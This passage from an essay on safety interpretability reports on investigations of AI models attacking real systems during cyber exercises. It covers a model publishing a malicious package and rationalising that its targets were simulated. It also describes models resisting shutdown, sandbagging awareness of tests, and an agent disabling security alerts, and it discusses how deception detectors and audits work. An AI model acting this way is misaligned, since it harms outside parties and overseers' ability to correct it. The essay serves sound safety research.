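Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents of its own a few days earlier. In one, a misconfiguration had connected Mythos 5's exercise to the internet, and the model published a malicious software package that real computers installed. Anthropic said at the time that the model seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it had made the claim "based solely on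 what Claude said it believed".

### Replays with different evidence

If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic tested this on the package incident by editing some of the earlier material to make the internet look more obviously real, then restarting the model shortly before the point where it had committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

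After a flat statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model was therefore deterred when it was certain that the target was real, but not when this was only a serious possibility.

Anthropic also suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. Without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model never stopped. When researchers inserted one, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

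The institute ran a similar experiment on its own incident, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from when the model was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. In some replays the model continued its task, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In others the researchers asked it whether an attack would do harm.

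After about four additions, the model's output described attacking as out of scope and harmful to a real person more than half the time. With all 16 additions, the model still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

Anthropic got a similar result in its own replays of the institute's incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The behaviour was therefore not a fluke, at least once the model had reached that point.

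Replays can also show that a reassuring outcome was unusual. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### Whether the model knew

The replays are strong evidence against an honest mistake about the target, but they do not show that Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm while it acted. It may have first considered the harm when asked about it directly. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Many of the attacks therefore look more like negligence than a decision to do harm. The researchers suggest that training in good conduct may carry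 over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task shapes the conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All the invalid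 arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer really was a person, so arguments for that conclusion were more likely to be sound. A fairer test would include cases where the maintainer was simulated, to see whether the model ever argued badly for the inconvenient conclusion that the maintainer was a person.

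Anthropic's comparison has a similar weakness. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output from the package incident on its own, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. But the copies were asked directly, and they had not read the prompt that told the original model it had no internet access. The original model may have reasonably relied on that false statement, which could account for some of the difference. This explains less well why the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its follow-up answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise.

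### What the activations added

Anthropic used two white-box tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The second tool, natural language autoencoders, gave a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated.

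The autoencoders also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" while the model answered follow-up questions. To reduce the risk of confabulation, Anthropic counted an answer only if at least ten of its tokens carried such a signal in at least three of five repeated readings. Of 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) met this threshold.

Anthropic calls all of this inconclusive and only weakly suggestive, and points out an innocent reading. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and would probably have carried on with the task, so the description might simply summarise the text. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model was rationalising, $R$ the innocent reading and $E$ the description. Then

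$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

If the description is about equally likely under both readings, the last fraction is close to 1 and the evidence barely changes the odds, even if the words sound alarming.

It would help to compare the incident with a case where the innocent reading predicts something different. Anthropic tried this with the research model, which often said it would not attack real targets and then continued anyway. Ten of the 210 answers where it did this showed a stable signal of rationalisation, compared with none of the answers where it accepted that its targets were real and stopped. At that rate, though, a comparison group of only 15 answers would contain no signals about half the time by chance.

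The main finding about Mythos 5 was that its conduct hardly depended on whether it said its target might be real. This finding came from replays, not from the model's activations. Access to internals helped much more in the language-switching case, where it suggested a cause nobody had thought of. Anthropic still most trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is hard to reconcile with its reason for withdrawing the July explanation.

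### What an explanation should have to pass

**Agreement between methods** is the strongest evidence when the methods can't go wrong for the same reason. The faulty training examples supported the autoencoder's descriptions well because they didn't come from the model's activations. The T-lens and the autoencoder both read activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Written reasoning and answers to questions both come from the model under suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on these and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify them, but they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning.

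**Changing the supposed cause** should have the effect that the explanation predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in a toy example where Opus 4.6's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. When a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the edited and original versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered in a random direction. The edit did not specify which kind of number to give, so the result supports the claim that the model's representation of the reward was affecting its choice.

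Replaying a real incident gives less clear evidence. The model's context still contains its earlier misconduct, and it may continue misbehaving for that reason alone. The simulated replies may also differ from those of real systems.

**Rival explanations** need separate tests because similar conduct can have different causes. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer limits might have prevented that incident, but adding many such clues about the maintainer did not change Mythos 5's conduct.

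The better behaviour of newer models also has rival explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested is the cause. In 100 invented scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models suspected one much more often. Anthropic has evidence that additional alignment training reduces biased reasoning on a separate test, so both may contribute. Suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could help separate the two causes.

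**Scrutiny by outsiders** matters because a developer has an interest in how its incidents are explained. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which was more comfortable for the company than the explanation that replaced it. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but an outsider might have objected sooner. The company has since published the transcript of the package incident and given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

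The institute's investigation is a partial check on Anthropic's. The two groups shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. The institute also ran the test in which the incident happened, which gives it an interest of its own. It is sharing its transcripts with METR too.

Outsiders also need information about a model's training to explain some incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test their suspicion that training had favoured finishing tasks over avoiding harm, because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. An outside body with transcripts and a copy of the model can repeat the replays, but without the training data it could not have found the untranslated replies that explained why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian.

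## Do these safety uses share one standard of success?

An investigator who explains why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian needs a correct account of one mistake. Someone who runs a deception detector needs few false alarms, and an auditor who reports that a model has no hidden objective needs evidence that the search would have found one. These are all safety-oriented interpretability, but they support different claims and go wrong in different ways:

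| Use | Claim sought | Usual measures | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception detector | This response is deceptive | Recall at a fixed false positive rate | Flags fiction, or misses a new kind of lie |
| Alignment audit | This model has, or lacks, a hidden objective | Share of planted flaws found, false accusations | Finds a habit but not the objective |
| List of dangerous features | Nothing in this model is dangerous | Coverage, accuracy of labels | Omits rare features |
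| Suppressing awareness of tests | The model would act this way if it suspected nothing | Change in misconduct, compared with random steering | Steering changes something else |
| Explanation of an incident | The model did this for this reason | Effect of changing the cause, independent evidence | Right theme, wrong detail |
| Debugging (for comparison) | This fault has this cause | Fault gone, other tasks unharmed | Repair damages something else |

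A single standard would have to apply to all five safety uses and distinguish them from debugging and from explanations for users. The main candidates are understanding of the model's mechanism, results on proxy tasks, actionability, and a profile of several measures.

### Understanding the mechanism

A method meets the standard of understanding if it correctly describes how a model produces its behaviour. Researchers test the description by changing something inside the model, as when they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California. This standard suits the search for hidden objectives. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability.

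But some safety uses work without much understanding. Google's misuse probes flag cyberattack requests without anyone needing to know how the model represents an attack. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering reduced the model's awareness of tests even though the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside it. Nor is understanding unique to safety work, since the engineer who traced the currency error through the bank's model also understood the mechanism.

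Researchers disagree about how much understanding is possible. Google DeepMind describes near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach. There are two obstacles. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models also now work as agents over many steps, which involves far more computation to explain than predicting a single word. Neel Nanda, who leads the team's shift away from this goal, no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to interviewer Robert Wiblin.

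Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata retrained an old image model with ordinary design improvements, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

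Cammarata's explanation is that neurons usually develop by adding related patterns to those they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If most neurons are like this, researchers may be able to study a network directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle it. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, though, and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For safety, knowing what a neuron responds to is also not the same as knowing what the model will do. Even if only 2% of poles were unexplained, that would leave 20,000 in every million.

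### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda and seven colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems they think matter for making human-level AI safe, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success on them is evidence of progress towards the real goal. The team calls this goal a North Star.

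The main example is evaluation awareness. The real goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers cannot experiment on those models yet, so the proxy task is to suppress the behaviour in a current model. If steering that model leads to misconduct, researchers have to check that it did so by removing the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and not in some other way.

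Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change. Models now do things that researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested. Better methods of planting flaws in models let researchers check their tools against known answers. The team had also been disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own.

The team also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, even if it is black-box. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and researchers wanted to know whether it was protecting itself. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models later occasionally resisted even when given this instruction,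 so confusion may not explain their behavior.

Anyone fixing an ordinary fault could have done the same thing. The team accepts that much of its work falls outside the usual definition of mechanistic interpretability, which is using a model's internals to explain its behaviour. It counts steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 as work on internals but not as interpretability, because the purpose was to control the model. Reading Gemini's reasoning explained the model's behaviour without using its internals.

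### The lesson from sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks it would have learned faster by using proxy tasks. At the time, it judged new designs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. One score for this compares the model's error in predicting text under three conditions. Let $L$ be the usual error, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ the error when the model runs on the reconstruction, and $L_0$ the error when researchers replace the activations with zeros. The share of loss recovered is

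$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

Suppose a new sparse autoencoder design raises the reconstruction score from 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. An auditor still doesn't know whether the tool is better at exposing a hidden objective, or what score would be good enough. Google DeepMind had the same problem. Its designs improved, but after six months the team felt it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could do what it hoped.

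Results on proxy tasks were clearer. Probes built from a few interpretable features mostly did not work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted they would because they expected them to be more robust. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen information. They did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person.

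The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset and use simpler methods. A result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 further supports this conclusion. The most effective direction for suppressing the model's awareness of tests came from a single pair of prompts, and years of work on features had not produced anything better.

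This is a strong argument against reconstruction as a standard of success, but an engineer may still need it to check whether an autoencoder's training has worked. A good reconstruction score does not show that the autoencoder will help someone detect deception or audit a model.

### How good a proxy has to be

A proxy task can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind imagines a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal.

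Even its favourite examples do not fully meet this test. In the 2025 auditing game, Anthropic let the teams investigate first, then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its root cause. Google DeepMind praises the game because it tests understanding directly. But the teams also received training data that included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. An auditor looking for a hidden objective that arose naturally might have no such documents to find.

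Whether a proxy is good enough also depends on what people want to infer from it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) compares tests with real use, without using interpretability. Models that often reasoned about how evaluators would judge them heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This somewhat surprised OpenAI, because people usually expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. But models that did well on the tests still tended to do well in real use.

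Here, the test was better at ranking models than at estimating how often they would misbehave. If proxy tasks for interpretability work similarly, they can help researchers choose between two tools but cannot show that the better one is reliable enough for a safety case. AuditBench, for instance, might rank tools correctly even if all of them would do much worse on a natural flaw. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that even the ranking may not hold, because tools that had succeeded on planted flaws did not improve predictions about natural behaviour.

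Proxy tasks fit all the safety uses, since every row of the table could have its own. But they are a method for choosing measures, and the measures still differ between uses. Proxy tasks also fit work with other aims, and Google DeepMind says it would take roughly the same approach if it had different goals.

Some safety work is distinctive because it needs a proxy. The bank's engineer can test the repair on new loan applications, which are what she cares about, but someone who wants to suppress evaluation awareness in future models can only test on a proxy. The team distinguishes proxy tasks from "applied interpretability", where the task is the objective. But its example of applied interpretability is monitoring for misuse, which is a safety use, so safety work falls on both sides of the distinction.

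### Whether this gives up on deeper science

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that demanding a clear path to impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo later said mechanistic interpretability was one of about two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good, so he was sorry to see a leading team abandon its deeper aim.

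The team had anticipated part of this in its post. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is giving up, and accepts that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. It is still optimistic about its chances of helping AI go well, which it does not think requires complete understanding. The team also allows that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They advise exploring freely for a limited time, often two weeks, then looking for a task that would show whether the insight is real.

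They think researchers already favour curiosity-driven work more than they should. The Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff and reverse engineering had 100 to 200. These estimates are rough, and some researchers appear under both headings, but they do not suggest that pragmatic work had crowded out reverse engineering.

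Rohin Shah, whose discussions with the team had influenced the post, replied that most progress comes from incremental work. He thinks methods such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if people could not know in advance that they had solved the problem. For Ngo, being able to know in advance is one sign of the scientific work he wants more of. The two disagree about what should count as success. A tool might satisfy Shah if it prevented a catastrophe, but if no one could prove beforehand that it would, it could not support a claim that a model is safe to release.

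A blogger who writes as Yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). Research can succeed by teaching us something true about a model or by improving a chosen score, and it often does one without the other. Yogesh fears that projects will survive based on the score alone. Work with activations involves overhead that black-box methods avoid, but it has to compete with them. The surviving projects will be those that beat black-box methods, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

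Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer may describe things the activation does not contain. Yogesh thinks this makes the tool a poor explanation and potentially a poor monitor.

Google DeepMind's post contains a partial answer, because a proxy task can itself measure understanding. If a researcher thinks one direction in the activations controls refusal, a good test is to remove it and see whether the model stops refusing. If a researcher thinks one sentence in the prompt caused a model to deceive someone, they can delete the sentence and see whether the deception stops. In both cases, the score improves only if the researcher has understood something.

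Natural language autoencoders have also done better than Yogesh's argument suggests, since they led researchers to the training examples that explained the replies in Russian. But Yogesh's concern about incentives remains. A field that funds only methods that already beat simple ones could drop a method just before it became useful. This risk matters most for models that hide their reasoning, because black-box methods may do well on today's proxy tasks and fail later.

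### Actionability

Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define these actions as decisions people would not have made without the insights.

Orgad and colleagues rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case would score high on concreteness, since it specifies when to end a session or withdraw the model, but low on validation, since nobody has tried it. Orgad and colleagues rate the analysis of Claude's activations during a 2025 safety audit high on both.

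They also provide a six-point checklist. Researchers should define a problem, identify their audience, propose concrete actions, try those actions to see whether they help, use large models and realistic data, and judge success by practical benefit. To show this benefit, a method should beat prompting and further training, work across different settings and leave the model's other abilities intact. If it produces explanations, its audience should find them useful.

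For a deception detector, the audience might be the team that monitors a coding agent, and the action might be to hold back a suspicious change until a person has read it. To validate this use, researchers would compare how much sabotage the team prevents with and without the detector, and count the hours the team spends on false alarms; an AUROC alone would not be enough. This test is considerably better than many existing ones, but few current papers would pass it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

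Actionability fits each safety use, but it was not meant to distinguish safety from other aims. Orgad and colleagues discuss clinicians who need to justify a diagnosis and policymakers who need to know whether a system complies with the rules. Their successful examples include work that found new ideas in a chess program and taught them to human players. A rejected loan applicant who corrects her reported income after reading an explanation has also done something she would not otherwise have done.

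Actionability also depends on more than the quality of a method. Suppose releasing a model with a hidden objective would cost $L$ and withholding a sound model would cost $C$. If the probability of a hidden objective is $p$, the developer should release the model when $pL < (1-p)C$, or

$$p < \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If $L$ is 19 times $C$, the threshold is 5%. A clean result from the earlier audit, which finds 15% of hidden objectives and never reports a false one, lowers a 10% chance of a hidden objective only to 8.6%, which is still above the threshold. The developer should withhold the model whatever the audit finds, just as it should without an audit, so the audit doesn't change the decision. The audit would need to find more than about 53% of hidden objectives for a clean result to justify release.

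If $L$ is only four times $C$, the threshold is 20% and the developer would release the model by default. The same audit is then actionable, because a bad result would stop the release. An auditor could therefore use the same method on the same model for two developers and meet the standard for only one of them.

If a developer was going to release a model anyway, a clean audit does not change the decision, so it is not actionable by Orgad and colleagues' definition, even if its reassurance is well founded. When a clean audit does lead to a release, researchers may never learn whether the decision was right, whereas a hospital can eventually see whether its diagnoses improved.

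### A profile of several measures

Barez and colleagues respond to the variety of claims with a framework that evaluates them on five dimensions and combines the results in a common protocol. The framework applies to claims about mechanisms in general, but safety is the main reason they want stronger evidence. They also cite recent calls for interpretability research to produce reproducible and falsifiable claims.

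A profile would need different measures for a detector than for an audit. A detector's profile could show its recall at a strict false positive rate, how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of lie, and how much it adds to a monitor that reads the transcript. The probes in *Telling FIBS* beat a transcript reader on unauthorised steps but did not beat a simpler method on hidden goals, so a profile would have been more informative than any single score.

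An audit's profile would start with the share of planted flaws the audit finds, and whether it finds the objective as well as the behaviour. The profile should also include how often the audit reports flaws in clean models, and its results when the same flaw is planted in several ways. The audit with natural language autoencoders would score well on root causes and poorly on finding behaviours. Its entry for clean models would be blank, so the developer could see that nobody had tested this.

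Profiles are also one way to answer Yogesh, since they can report understanding separately from performance. A natural language autoencoder that helped auditors but often invented details would get a good score for performance and a separate, bad score for understanding.

But a profile often cannot say which method is better. One method clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If two methods differ on five unrelated measures, the chance that one of them wins on all five is

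$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{16}.$$

In most other cases, someone has to decide how much each measure matters. A monitoring team would give a lot of weight to false alarms, while an investigator with one transcript to explain might hardly care about them. A profile can therefore cover all the safety uses, but only because the measures can be weighted differently for each one, and it could cover debugging just as easily.

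### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change at Anthropic similar to Google DeepMind's. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

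Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more, and a monitor that reads the model's activations will become more valuable even if it doesn't improve.

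Another reason is the recent series of incidents, including Mythos 5's attacks on real systems. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. The investigations also have to produce explanations that the public can follow, so this safety use shares a requirement with user-facing explanations.

These priorities favour two rows of the table, detectors and explanations of incidents. They give less support to a complete list of dangerous features, which would need the kind of full decomposition that the team used to put first. The favoured uses have in common that Anthropic expects them to be useful soon, but their requirements still differ. A monitor has to work on millions of responses with few false alarms, whereas an investigator can spend weeks on one transcript.

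Both companies' changes also reflect judgements about time. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Someone who expected dangerous AI to take 50 years to arrive could accept the same evidence about sparse autoencoders and still decide that complete understanding is the better goal.

### The case for one aim

Three things connect the safety uses, though their measures differ. The first is that most of them start from the possibility that the model is concealing something, which is also the premise behind the six claims that set safety work apart. Detectors are needed because a model may lie, audits because it may hide an objective, and steering against awareness of being tested because it may behave well only in tests. An incident may also need an explanation that does not rely on the model's own account, as Anthropic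 learned when it withdrew its first explanation of the Mythos 5 attacks.

In all these uses, a white-box tool is also worth using only if it reveals things that prompting, transcripts and written reasoning do not. Engineers make this comparison too, but they usually have no reason to think that a fault will adapt. In safety work, the comparison may change for all the uses at once. If models stop writing out the reasoning that matters, text monitors, black-box auditors and investigators who read transcripts all lose the same source of evidence.

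The results of these safety uses often inform the same decisions, such as whether to continue a training run, release a model or withdraw it. To make such decisions, OpenAI combines tests, observations of real use and searches by auditor agents, and does not consider any one of them sufficient. Interpretability could add to this evidence. In principle, Bayes' rule provides a common unit for all of it, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a result if the model has a hidden objective, divided by its probability if the model has none.

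A clean result from the audit that finds 15% of hidden objectives only slightly lowers the odds of a hidden objective, multiplying them by 0.85. A clean result from an audit that found 95% would multiply them by 0.05. If two methods fail independently, a developer can multiply their factors, and so could compare quite different methods by how much each should change its estimate of those odds.

### The case for several

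The likelihood ratio works as a common unit only if researchers know the probabilities, which they mostly don't for a model that conceals its objectives. It also isn't specific to safety, since doctors use it to interpret medical tests. And it can't capture everything people want from an explanation. For example, "the model misread its instructions" and "the model ignored its instructions" may fit a hidden objective equally badly but require different fixes.

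A method that succeeds at one use can also be nearly worthless for another. On a million responses from an entirely honest model, the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 alarms. If 100 of the responses were deceptive, it would raise about 10,094. Even if the errors were independent and the auditor knew the exact false positive rate, the number of alarms from an honest model would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 99. The auditor could not distinguish the extra 94 alarms from this variation, and so could not tell from the number of alarms whether the model ever deceives anyone, even though the detector catches 95% of deceptive responses.

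Different uses can also require opposite settings of the same tool. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught far more false reports at a looser threshold. An investigator with a few hundred transcripts would probably accept the extra false alarms, but a company that monitors millions of conversations could not.

The premise that a model may be concealing something does not cover every safety use either. In misuse, the user may be hiding something, and the request usually contains the evidence, so the most successful safety probes are among those that depend least on concealment by the model, the problem that is supposed to unite the field. OpenAI also describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it took an instruction not to send Slack messages to include them. This is a safety problem even if the agent concealed nothing, and a clearer instruction might have prevented it.

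Such cases are hard to separate from debugging. The researchers who explained the replies in Russian found a fault in the training data, as an engineer might have done, and those who studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown fixed it by rewriting the prompt. But neither group could assume before investigating that the cause was harmless. An investigation can begin as a safety question and end as ordinary debugging, once the evidence has ruled out the explanations that would make the model untrustworthy elsewhere.

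This suggests that many of the safety uses share a check on evidence, though they have no common score. The check is whether a model with something to hide would have produced the same reassuring result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in 100 scenarios, but this result failed the check because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could also have scored zero. The faulty training examples behind the replies in Russian passed because the model could not have invented them. If an engineer has no reason to suspect concealment, the check adds nothing to testing the repair. An auditor needs it, but it doesn't show how many hidden objectives the audit would miss.
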